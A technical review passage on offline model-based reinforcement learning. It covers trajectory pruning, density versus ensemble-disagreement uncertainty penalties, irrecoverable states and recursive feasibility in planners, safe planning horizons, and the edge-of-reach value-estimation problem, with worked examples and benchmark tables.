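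Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, base a planning method on this difference. They argue that a model may predict well in some sparse regions if the pattern there is simple, and that avoiding all such regions makes a planner too conservative. Their planner, MOPP, proposes actions that vary more than those in the data. At each simulated step it draws several candidates and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. It then discards every plan that contains a step on which the networks disagree by more than a set limit, so a plan through a sparse region is kept if the networks agree about it.

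If fewer than a fifth of the plans pass, MOPP readmits the least uncertain of the rest until it has a fifth. If 12 of 100 plans pass, for example, it readmits eight. This ensures that MOPP always has an action available, but the limit no longer caps the uncertainty of the plans it uses. MOPP then averages the surviving plans, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher predicted returns, so a readmitted plan whose return the model badly overestimates could dominate the average.

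MOPP outperformed MBOP, an earlier offline planner that stays closer to the recorded behaviour, on most of the D4RL tasks for the three robots. It did better than MOPO on data from partly or fully trained policies and worse on more varied data. These results show that MOPP is competitive, but they do not show that its advantage came from using sparse regions where the model was accurate, because MOPP also used different networks and proposed actions differently.

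*Beyond Penalization* (2026) concludes that a well-trained model predicts the results of moderately unfamiliar actions reliably enough to be useful. Its method uses a learned model to decide which out-of-distribution actions to discourage. The resulting policies were consistently worse when the model had received 10,000 or 20,000 training steps instead of the full 100,000. On one half-cheetah dataset, using a poorly trained model could be worse than using none. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured how well the policies performed rather than how accurately the model predicted. Sobal and colleagues' planner, which coped with new mazes made of familiar corridors, gives some support to the same conclusion.

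### Objections to density as a measure

The ranking of states by density depends on the coordinates that describe them. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this undermines the use of density to detect unusual inputs even if the density model is perfect. Suppose a drone's recordings are distributed by height as follows:

| Height | Share of recordings | Density per metre | Density per doubling of height |
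|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 m | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2–4 m | 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4–8 m | 60% | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The same recordings give different densities depending on how the engineer measures height. In metres, the lowest band is twice as dense as the highest, and a threshold of 0.2 per metre would keep the drone below 2 metres. If the engineer uses the logarithm of height instead, the highest band is twice as dense as the lowest, and a threshold of 0.4 per doubling would keep the drone above 4 metres.

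Le Lan and Dinh conclude that detecting anomalies by density relies on strong, unstated assumptions, which users ought to state. Density in the chosen coordinates may not reflect where the model is accurate, so that assumption needs testing. This is true even though an engineer has to choose coordinates anyway, because the squared error used to fit the dynamics also depends on them, and even though simple changes of unit are harmless. Switching from metres to feet, for example, divides every density by the same number and preserves their order. Disagreement between networks depends less on the choice of coordinates, because relabelling heights, which changes the density at each height, leaves the predictions of a given set of networks unchanged.

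A second objection concerns the density models that engineers can actually train. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) raises the problem that deep generative models, such as normalising flows, can rate unfamiliar inputs as likely. Part of this problem would remain even if the density were estimated perfectly. A normal distribution in 23 dimensions is about 100,000 times denser at its centre than at a typical data point. Yet a typical point lies 4.8 standard deviations from the centre, and fewer than one in a billion lies within one standard deviation of it. The centre would pass any density threshold that the data pass, although no recording is likely to be near it. The agent's model might still predict well there, since the data surround the centre, but the high density would not be evidence of nearby recordings.

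How much this matters for control depends on the density model and on the kind of unfamiliar state the agent meets. One can test this by giving several density models the same familiar and unfamiliar inputs, then training a policy with each.

### Comparing density estimators as penalties

Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, ran such a comparison. Their method, GORMPO, subtracts a penalty from predicted reward when estimated density falls below a threshold:

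r̃ = r̂ − λ tanh(max(τ − log p(ŝ′, a), 0))

GORMPO sets its threshold τ so that 1% of held-out data fall below it. There is no penalty above τ. The penalty is 0.46λ when log density is 0.5 below τ, and almost λ, its maximum, when log density is 3 below. GORMPO is therefore a soft rule despite its threshold, because a large enough predicted reward can outweigh the penalty.

The density p is the joint density of the predicted next state and the action. It leaves out the state in which the agent took the action, so an unfamiliar transition can go unpenalised if it leads to a familiar state. Tumay and colleagues therefore describe the density as an indication of coverage rather than a direct measure of the model's accuracy.

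They compared kernel density estimates with four kinds of generative model. A variational autoencoder compresses each input and reconstructs it, a diffusion model learns to remove added noise, and a neural ODE is a normalising flow that transforms the data continuously. The fourth was a standard normalising flow. To make coverage sparse, they removed between 22% and 27.5% of the samples from D4RL datasets for the three robots. They then added the penalty to MBPO and to MOBILE, a 2023 method that already penalises disagreement between its models. The table gives the average scores over three training runs for the generative models:

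| Density model | Half-cheetah, MBPO | Hopper, MBPO | Walker, MBPO | Half-cheetah, MOBILE | Hopper, MOBILE | Walker, MOBILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 104.0 | 95.2 | 116.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 89.9 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 106.0 | 113.0 | 117.0 |
| Normalising flow | 86.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 104.6 | 95.5 | 118.0 |
| Diffusion model | 85.7 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 103.0 | 113.0 | 117.0 |
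| Neural ODE | 80.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 104.8 | 112.9 | 49.2 |

Every density penalty in the table improved MBPO on the half-cheetah, but none raised it far above a random policy on the hopper or walker. MOBILE, which penalises disagreement, scored 95.2 on the hopper and 116.0 on the walker without any density penalty. The two methods differ in other ways too, but on these tasks a density penalty was clearly no substitute for a method that penalises disagreement.

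Adding density to MOBILE made little difference in most cases. The main gain, from 95.2 to 113.0 on the hopper, may be due to chance. MOBILE's three hopper runs had a standard deviation of 24.5, about what two runs near 113 and one near 60 would produce. On the walker, the neural ODE more than halved the score, and results varied widely between runs. On the original medium-quality hopper dataset, with no samples removed, all three density models that Tumay and colleagues tried scored below MOBILE's published result.

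Tumay and colleagues also tested how well each density model could distinguish recorded data from copies shifted by random noise. The normalising flow did best for the hopper and walker, and the variational autoencoder did best for the half-cheetah. The diffusion model did worst, giving nearly the same likelihood to recorded and shifted data, which illustrates the second objection. Kernel density estimates ranked the data well but performed near chance when a threshold had to separate recorded from shifted data.

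Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally leads to better policies, with exceptions where the dynamics are uncertain. The hopper is the clearest exception. With MOBILE, the flow, which detected shifted data best, scored 95.5, while the diffusion model, which detected it worst, scored 113.0. They suggest that the diffusion model's very low likelihoods kept the penalty near its maximum, which made the policy cautious. But a penalty that is nearly the same everywhere does little to distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones, so even if this result is not due to chance, it is poor evidence that density guided the agent.

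A further test used records from 379 patients on heart pumps. The policy had to reduce the pump's power gradually while keeping the patient stable. The neural ODE was the best detector in this test and gave the highest reward for stability among the GORMPO policies. The penalties from the diffusion model and the variational autoencoder stayed at zero throughout training, so they had no effect. No method was best at all three goals of stability, timely reduction and avoiding abrupt changes, and all the evaluations took place in a simulator.

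To choose λ, Tumay and colleagues tried several values and ran the resulting policies in the simulator for 100 episodes. That is easy with a simulated robot, but an engineer who can't safely test a real machine has no equivalent way to find out whether the penalty is large enough.

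## Why checking only the steps in the plan can fail

Better estimates of data density and model error would improve thresholds and penalties. But both apply only to the steps in the plan, so a planner that uses either would still ignore data density beyond the last step.

### Irrecoverable states

The drone that was too close to the tree to turn was in an irrecoverable state. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, a concept set out in the paper *Inevitable collision states*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) applies a similar definition to any set of states an engineer declares unsafe.

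The same definition applies to data if "unsafe" is replaced with "unfamiliar". At density level c, a state is irrecoverable if at least one action there has density c or more, but every sequence of actions from it eventually includes a state-action pair with density below c. As Kang points out, whether a state is irrecoverable depends on the level chosen. An agent that cannot stay above one density may be able to stay above a lower one forever.

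### A worked example

In Example 7.1 of their paper, Kang and colleagues describe a planner that enters an irrecoverable state even though it is given the exact dynamics and data density. The agent starts at 0 on a number line, and its states and actions are whole numbers. Taking action a in state s moves it to s + a and earns a reward of a.

The dataset depends on the planning horizon. For H = 3, it could come from a player who records runs of four actions each. In half of the runs, the player steps left three times, to −3, and then stays put for one action. In the other half, the player steps right three times, to 3, and then takes one of K actions at random. With K = 10, these actions are the numbers 0 to 9. Each familiar pair makes up a quarter of half the data, or 1/8, and each of the ten random actions 1/80.

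| State | Recorded actions | Probability of each pair | Status at c = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 1/8 | Recoverable |
| −2 and −1 | −1 | 1/8 | Recoverable |
| 0 | −1 and +1 | 1/8 | Recoverable |
| 1 and 2 | +1 | 1/8 | Irrecoverable |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, …, 9 | 1/80 | Out of distribution |

Every other pair has probability zero. The table follows the formulas in the paper's appendix. The accompanying text swaps H and −H in places. For example, it attributes the player's erratic behaviour to state −H instead of H.

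The planner checks three steps against a threshold of c = 1/8.

1. In state 0, exactly two plans pass. Stepping right three times earns +3 and stepping left three times earns −3. Every step in both plans has density 1/8. The planner picks the plan to the right and executes its first step.
2. In state 1, it plans again. The only familiar action is +1, which leads to state 2, where the only familiar action is again +1. The third step would then start from state 3, where no action has a density above 1/80. No three-step plan passes.
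3. Turning back does not pass either. The action −1 would take the agent straight back to 0, but nobody recorded it in state 1, so its density is zero.

The agent's next step depends on what the designer has it do in this case. Kang and colleagues assume that it continues with the only familiar action and so reaches state 3. In their experiments, a backup policy took over whenever none of the sampled actions passed the check. For the density threshold, they trained this policy to choose high-density actions. Such a policy would also step right twice here and then face ten equally unfamiliar actions. Increasing K can make the density in state 3 arbitrarily low.

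Had the agent gone left, it would have lost 3 units of reward on the way to −3, where it could repeat the action 0 forever at density 1/8. Under a constraint on the lowest density still to come, the first step right would score 1/80 and the first step left 1/8, and the constraint would rule out the step right.

An uncertainty penalty based on density would not have helped the planner choose between its two plans. Since all the steps have the same density, the penalty lowers both scores by the same amount, and the plan that scored +3 still ranks above the one that scored −3, however large λ is.

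The planner gets stuck because each new plan contains one step that the previous plan did not. After the first step right, the other two steps of the old plan still pass, but the old check didn't ensure that a permitted step existed to follow them. The check doesn't guarantee what control engineers call recursive feasibility, which means that if a permitted plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Kang and colleagues' theory has the same gap. For a planner with a density threshold, it gives a lower limit on the density that the agent can maintain for up to H steps. For any later step, the lower limit on the logarithm of the density is minus infinity, so the theory allows the density to be arbitrarily low.

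### Entering the trap and being misled by the model

When the agent steps right, it correctly predicts the states, the densities and the reward of 3, so this is not model exploitation. Model error matters only after the agent has arrived.

Suppose the planner used a learned model fitted to 20 of the player's runs, or 80 transitions. The model would have ten examples of each familiar pair and one example of each action in state 3. It would have none from states 4 to 12, where nine of those ten actions lead. From state 3 onwards, the planner would therefore be prone to model exploitation.

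In this example, the planner fails because it can no longer satisfy a constraint that every step of its first plan satisfied. The example does not show the planner losing reward, since larger actions do earn more on this number line and a planner that knows f is in no danger beyond state 3. In practice, the failure matters to the extent that the constraint identifies where a learned model is reliable.

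The planner in the example already has perfect dynamics and density models, so more accurate models would not stop the agent from stepping right. More runs by the same player would not stop it either, because density is a share of the data rather than a count. A million more runs would leave every density in the table unchanged, although they would give the model much more data about state 3. The designer needs recordings of different behaviour, or a check that accounts for what happens after the plan ends.

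### What the trap depends on

The trap depends on three conditions, and the agent escapes it if any one of them fails.

Short-term reward has to favour the trap. If the reward were −a, the plan to the left would earn +3 and the plan to the right −3. The agent would go left and could stay at −3 indefinitely. The planner would be just as short-sighted, and would avoid the trap only because the reward happened to favour going left. If every action earned the same reward, the choice between the plans would be arbitrary.

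The unfamiliar region also has to lie beyond the last step the planner checks. A four-step plan to the right includes an action in state 3, with a density of 1/80, so a planner with H = 4 rejects it. The only four-step plan that passes is to go left three times and then stay.

Finally, the trap requires that no familiar action leads back. Suppose the player had also recorded −1 in state 1, as often as each of the other familiar pairs. Each of the nine pairs would then have density 1/9, and the designer could set c to 1/9. The three-step planner would still start by stepping right. In state 1, continuing right would fail the check, so its best permitted plan would be to step back and then go right twice. Once back at 0, it would choose to step right again. The agent would alternate between 0 and 1 forever, earning nothing overall but never leaving the data. A familiar way to stay in state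 3 would also remove the trap. If the player had always chosen 0 there, that action would have density 1/8 and the agent could stay at 3 as safely as at −3.

### For every horizon, some dataset

With the original dataset, lengthening the horizon has the following effect:

| Horizon | First state with no permitted plan |
|---|---|
| H = 1 | 3 |
| H = 2 | 2 |
| H = 3 | 1 |
| H = 4 | None, because the agent goes left |

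A planner that looks two or three steps ahead discovers the problem earlier than one that looks a single step ahead, but still too late, because the agent cannot recover once it has taken the first step right.

Kang and colleagues claim that for every horizon H and any density level above zero, some dataset leads the planner to a state where no action exceeds that level. They do not claim that one dataset traps planners of every horizon, and this one does not, since a planner with H = 4 avoids the trap. To trap a four-step planner, the player would have to record runs of five actions and make the random choice in state 4. Each familiar pair would then have probability 1/10. For a horizon of 20 steps, that probability would be 1/42.

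The falling probabilities limit this construction. At c = 1/8, no more than eight pairs can have the required probability, whatever the dataset. A plan with nine permitted steps must therefore use some pair twice, and the agent could repeat the steps between the two uses forever. So no dataset on the number line could trap a nine-step planner at that threshold if the planner knows f and P. The argument does not extend to a drone or a robot, because their states are continuous. A region of high density contains infinitely many states, so the agent can take any number of steps through it without repeating one.

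Control theorists have reached a similar conclusion about physical constraints. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) notes that a sufficiently long horizon guarantees recursive feasibility, but that the length needed is generally unknown. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) review results for planners that put no special condition on where a plan ends. One well-known approach requires the permitted states to form a control-invariant set, meaning that the agent can stay within the set forever if it acts suitably. Perez and colleagues call this very hard to ensure. A later approach relaxes the requirement but typically needs very long horizons, and long plans take more computation and accumulate more prediction error.

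In the example, the states with a familiar action at c = 1/8 run from −3 to 2. They do not form a control-invariant set, because the only familiar action in state 2 leads out of the set. The states from −3 to 0 do form one.

### Momentum

Irrecoverable states are common in machines that cannot stop immediately. A textbook passage, *The region of inevitable collision*, describes a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a wall. It will hit the wall in 0.07 seconds, and no steering or braking can prevent that. At low speeds, almost the only states that make a collision inevitable are the collisions themselves, but the number of such states grows dramatically with speed. If the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 48 metres from 100 km/h.

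Thomas and colleagues point out that momentum also limits how far ahead a driver has to plan. A car that can stop in 3.5 seconds never needs to look further ahead than that to avoid a stationary obstacle. They assume that some number H* exists such that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H* steps. They did not know H* for their simulated robots, so they used simulated runs of 10 steps, which worked slightly better than 5. H* can be large, since 3.5 seconds is 175 steps at 0.02 seconds per step. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) makes a similar assumption, because without one, safe control could require perfect knowledge of the dynamics over arbitrarily long horizons.

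*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) shows the failure in a system with only a position and a velocity, controlled by a planner with an exact model. The position must not exceed 10, each step lasts 0.05 seconds, and full braking reduces the velocity by 1 per step. From a velocity of 10, the system travels 2.75 units before it stops, so it has to start braking by position 7.25. Fink starts the system near that position with a planning horizon of five steps, half the number it needs to stop. The planner finds a permitted plan in each of the first five cycles but none in the sixth, and the simulation ends with an error.

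Fink then reruns the simulation with a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end inside a control-invariant set. The system now stops in time with the same five-step horizon. The first controller must therefore have braked too gently at some point while every position it checked was still within the limit. The terminal constraint works because the last state of each plan always has a permitted next step, so the planner can extend the old plan by one step if it finds nothing better.

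*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) reports the same kind of failure for a simulated vehicle that had to stay between two boundaries. Without terminal constraints, the vehicle reached states near the boundary from which no available control policy could keep it inside. Terminal constraints designed for a single version of the dynamics also failed, because the set they used was not invariant when the dynamics varied. Constraints designed for all possible versions worked.

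### Irreversible steps and missing recordings

A state can also be irrecoverable without any momentum. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines a dead end as a patient's condition that leads to death under every possible treatment policy. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, gives the example of an object that has fallen to the floor beyond the robot's reach. Even if the chance of such an accident is 0.1% at each step, a robot has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one.

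But whether a step can be physically reversed does not determine whether it takes the agent out of its data. If the recordings include thousands of steps with the object lying on the floor, the robot can remain in that situation indefinitely and stay in-distribution, although it can no longer do its job. On the number line, the agent could physically turn back from state 1 at any time, and only the lack of recordings makes the state irrecoverable. Similarly, braking saves the car from a collision but keeps it in-distribution only if somebody has recorded it standing still in such a place.

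The number of traps therefore depends on how the data were collected as well as on the physics. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional system that spirals away from the origin unless a suitable controller holds it in place. In one dataset, the actions were random and centred on zero, so the most familiar actions almost everywhere were small ones, which let the system drift outwards. At a high density level, the agent could stay in-distribution only in a very small region around the origin. The other dataset came from a controller that stabilised the system, with some noise added. Most of its high-density region was recoverable, because the familiar actions kept the system in place.

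In a third dataset, the recordings formed a ring around the origin. From some starting points in the ring, the agent could circle inside it indefinitely by following the system's natural rotation. From another starting point, also in the high-density region, the agent left the ring under the same policy, and no other policy could have kept it inside. This difference depended on where the dynamics would carry the agent next and could not be predicted from the density at the starting points.

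## Why planning further ahead is not a simple cure

Planning further ahead can help a short-sighted planner. On the number line, a planner that checked four steps instead of three avoided the trap. But with a learned model, a longer plan also accumulates more prediction error, which the planner can exploit.

### The effective horizon

Many planning methods have no fixed last step. They weight the reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

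Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that when a model is estimated from data, planning with a shorter horizon than the task's own can produce a better policy. They treat the horizon as a limit on complexity. Fitting a curve with too many terms to a few noisy points will fit the noise, and planning with too long a horizon can cause a similar error. If the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so errors in the predicted next state cannot affect the choice of action. As γ rises, more policies could be the best one under some possible model, and chance features of the data have more influence on which one the planner picks. They derived bounds on the resulting loss from a count of such policies and from a more general measure of complexity.

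Suppose the drone can collect a reward of 5 now or a reward of 4 after 20 steps. The task's own γ is 0.99, so waiting is worth 4 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 3.3 and the drone should take the 5. But there are few recordings of the later reward, and the model's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. A planner that uses γ = 0.99 will wrongly wait about 24% of the time. With γ = 0.9, it waits only if the estimate exceeds 41, so it almost never makes this mistake.

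If the later reward were really 10, waiting would be worth 8.2. The planner with γ = 0.99 would then correctly wait about 90% of the time, while the one with γ = 0.9 would still take the 5. A shorter horizon helps only if it prevents more bad choices than it causes. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies properties of the rewards and dynamics that limit the loss from short horizons when the model is accurate. The right horizon therefore depends on the task as well as the data.

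### A safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how much horizon a given model error allows. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model error δ is the largest total variation distance, over all state-action pairs, between the true and predicted distributions of the next state. This distance is the most by which the two distributions differ on the probability of any event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The designer also chooses ε, the largest reversal to tolerate. No set of policies contains a reversal larger than ε under both the true dynamics and the model if the effective horizon is at most

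H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The bound is tight, so no longer horizon would be safe for every pair of models with that δ. If ε is 1, the most that a single step can earn, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Largest model error, δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Discount factor, γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 steps | 0.667 |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.909 |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 0.990 |

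Making the model a hundred times more accurate lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold, from 11 steps to 101. This is partly because ε stays at 1 while the largest possible return grows from 11 to 101, so the tolerance becomes stricter relative to the return. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the largest possible return, the safe horizon is at least 10 steps for δ = 0.01 and at least 1,000 for δ = 0.0001.

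A short safe horizon is consistent with the trap on the number line, where a short horizon caused the failure. The safe horizon comes from a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards without cutting them off. With an effective horizon of 11, a reward 30 steps ahead still has about 6% of its full weight, whereas the three-step planner gave no weight to anything after its third step. That planner also had an exact model of the dynamics, so δ was 0 and the formula would allow any horizon. Its density constraint made it get stuck, and the theorem doesn't cover that constraint because it concerns only how policies rank by reward.

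The formula also applies one error bound everywhere. If a drone's model is nearly exact over the field but very inaccurate in the forest, δ is close to 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is about 2 steps, even if the drone never leaves the field. Total variation ignores how far off a prediction is. When the dynamics are deterministic, a wrong prediction gives δ = 1 whether it misses by a millimetre or a kilometre. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, but dividing the drone's surroundings into a fine grid would not solve this problem. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding the trade-off than for setting a real robot's horizon.

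A planner can instead use a different horizon in each state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to estimate the largest cumulative model error around each state and set the horizon accordingly. The agent learned its tasks significantly more efficiently than the comparison methods. But this rule shortens the plan wherever the model is poor nearby. If a planner also used that horizon to check data density, it would look the shortest distance ahead when it was closest to an unfamiliar region.

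### A short horizon with replanning

Some planners avoid large prediction errors in practice by planning a short way ahead and replanning often. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes one that takes five action sequences from a learned policy and improves each with a single step of gradient ascent through the model. To look for model exploitation, the paper compares predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright. With a planning horizon of 15 steps, the average differences were quite small over 30 test episodes, ten for each of three training runs.

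Spieler and Behnke think the short horizon is probably the reason, and that replanning may also have helped, but they did not vary either in this test. The small number of candidates may have helped too, since the best of five similar plans is likely to be less overrated than the best of a thousand varied ones. This version of the planner had no uncertainty penalty, so a penalty cannot be the reason. The planner averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000 on the task, so the result does not show whether predictions would remain accurate for an agent that had mastered it. Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that the models may also be less accurate on other tasks.

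Their other experiments show that a planning horizon can be too short or too long. On three of four tasks, an earlier method that planned one step ahead scored worse than the policy it started from, which they attribute to myopic optimisation. One version of their own planner normally looked three steps ahead, and extending its horizon sometimes reduced performance. They suggest this happened because the model was inaccurate over plans longer than those used in its training.

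### Extending foresight with a value function

A value function at the end of the plan lets a planner account for later steps without simulating them. During training, each transition from *s* to *s′* moves the estimate V̂(s) towards r + γV̂(s′). One update passes information back by one step, so after many updates V̂ can reflect rewards hundreds of steps away.

An ordinary value function covers only reward. If the designer penalises unfamiliar steps during training, as MOPO and MOReL do, V̂ includes the future penalties as well. Take the number line again, and suppose that the first step with a density below 1/8 costs 10 and ends the episode. Without discounting, the correct values are:

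| State | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −8 | −9 | −10 |

Even a planner that simulates only one step now avoids the trap. In state 0, stepping right earns 1 and leads to a state worth −8, for a total of −7. Stepping left earns −1 and leads to a state worth −2, for a total of −3. The penalty in state 3 has lowered the values of states 1 and 2, so even a one-step simulation from state 0 reflects it.

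The penalty can still be too small to deter the agent. If it were 5 instead of 10, going right would be worth 3 − 5 = −2, which is better than −3, so the agent would enter the trap. Discounting also reduces the effect of a distant penalty. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 that is 100 steps away lowers the value by only 3.7.

The value function also has to be accurate where plans end. The main version of the planner in *Dream-MPC* subtracts a penalty from a plan's score when several value networks disagree, both during the plan and at its last state. On a dog-running task, Spieler and Behnke found that episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns and tended to have larger value errors. But when they added the same penalty to TD-MPC2's own planner, average performance fell on all three groups of tasks they tested. In one group, the average fell from 761 to 166, almost entirely because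 of a single reaching task. Penalising disagreement can therefore make a planner worse, even if disagreement is associated with low returns and value errors.

They also measured TD-MPC2's value errors on the dog task during training. The values were too high at first, as Lin and colleagues had found, but too low by the end. Errors in the value function can therefore make the agent avoid good states as well as approach bad ones.

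### The edge-of-reach problem

A value function can fail even when the dynamics model is perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) traced one such failure to how methods like MOPO generate training data. These methods simulate runs of k steps from recorded states, keeping k small so that model errors do not accumulate. A state is edge-of-reach if step k is the earliest step at which any policy can reach it.

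Suppose a drone moves along a corridor, at most one position per step. The recordings cover positions 0 to 10, and each simulated run lasts three steps. A run that starts at position 10 can reach position 13 only on its last step, so the drone never tries an action from there. Training uses the estimate at 13 to update the estimate at 12, but never updates the estimate at 13 itself.

If every step earns 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the true value of every position is 10. Suppose the untrained network estimates the value of position 13 as 50. The update for moving right from 12 then gives 0.1 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.6. The next updates give 49.2 for moving right from 11 and 48.8 for moving right from position 10, which is inside the recorded range. The policy therefore learns to head for position 13. Because a neural network generalises between nearby inputs, raising the estimate at 12 can also raise the one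 at 13, which raises the one at 12 again, so the estimates can grow without limit.

An agent that could keep acting after it reached position 13 would discover the mistake. Simulating more runs doesn't help here, because they all stop in the same place. The failure resembles model exploitation in that the policy pursues an overestimate, but the model may predict the next state and reward correctly.

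To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and left everything else unchanged. With no model error, uncertainty penalties are zero, so all methods that rely on them become the same. The table compares MOBILE, one of these methods, with RAVL, which Sims and colleagues developed. The D4RL datasets come from a partly trained policy ("medium"), from that policy's training history ("mixed"), or from a combination of medium and expert data.

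| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
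| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE's average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5. The paper calls this complete failure, which is accurate for five of the nine datasets, where scores fell by 84% or more. Scores hardly changed on two of the half-cheetah datasets.

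Sims and colleagues isolated the cause in a smaller experiment, a two-dimensional task with exactly known dynamics. Simulated runs lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance rose at first, then collapsed as the value estimates exploded, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Training succeeded when they supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, a correction that applied to just 0.4% of the states the agent visited during training.

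RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, is a practical substitute for this correction, since the correct values are normally unknown. It trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in each update:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

Here Qₙ(s, a) is the n-th network's estimate of the total reward after taking action *a* in state *s*, and π is the current policy. At position 12, which training corrects, the networks might all estimate close to 10, so taking the lowest changes little. At position 13, they might give 50, 20, 5 and −10. RAVL would use −10, and the policy would learn to avoid the edge instead of seeking it. An extra training term keeps the networks from becoming too similar. RAVL has no penalty for dynamics uncertainty, yet it averaged 93.8 on the nine datasets with the learned model and 96.0 with the true dynamics.

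These results suggest a different reason why penalties like MOPO's help. Uncertainty about the dynamics tends to be high far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalising uncertainty also discourages the agent from visiting those states. Sims and colleagues found a positive correlation between dynamics penalties and disagreement among the value networks. They also checked whether overestimated rewards could explain why values exploded with the learned model. That would have required predicted rewards of around 100 million, but the predictions stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards.

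Model error can still matter on other tasks. The paper acknowledges that the learned models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, and suggests combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty where models are less accurate. How conservatively RAVL values a state depends on whether simulated runs can reach it, not on how close it is to the recorded data. A three-step run may easily reach a state just outside the data, and if the learned model wrongly predicts a high reward there, nothing in RAVL specifically steers the agent away.

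### Long simulated runs without pessimism

Planning further ahead reduces γᴴ, the weight of the value estimate at the end of a simulated run of H steps. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. The simulated rewards make up the rest of the total, so longer runs help only if those rewards are more accurate than the estimate they replace.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* presents NEUBAY, a method that relies on this effect. It trains 100 networks and treats each as a hypothesis about the true dynamics. Each simulated run uses a single network throughout, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to adjust as it gathers evidence about the dynamics. NEUBAY does not subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward, but it stops a run when the networks' predictions differ more than they do on any recorded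 state-action pair. Stopping carries no penalty, unlike entering MOReL's halt state, because the value estimate at that point still counts toward the return.

To keep long simulations from diverging, NEUBAY rescales the features inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without this, the predicted states in one half-cheetah test diverged after about 10 steps. With it, the 75th percentile of run length was between 64 and 512 steps in 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes.

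Stopping earlier made the results much worse. The researchers lowered the disagreement limit from the maximum across recorded pairs in the dataset to the 99.9th, 99th or 90th percentile. The average score on 12 D4RL datasets for the three robots fell from 80.1 to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5, respectively. In the runs that failed, value estimates were far too high, which supports Sims and colleagues' diagnosis. The stricter limit on uncertainty forced the agent to rely on worse value estimates, even though it might seem the more cautious choice.

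The case for dropping pessimism altogether is weaker. NEUBAY's average of 80.1 on those 12 datasets is close to the best competing method's 83.6, but it was further behind on the other three groups of tasks: 64.7 against 73.3, 21.1 against 28.1 and 28.8 against 64.9. It did best with low-quality or moderately varied data and was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. Adding a small uncertainty penalty made almost no difference to the 12-dataset average, while a large one reduced it to 57.4. But on one hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY also used two settings chosen for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in such comparisons but impossible when testing is unsafe.

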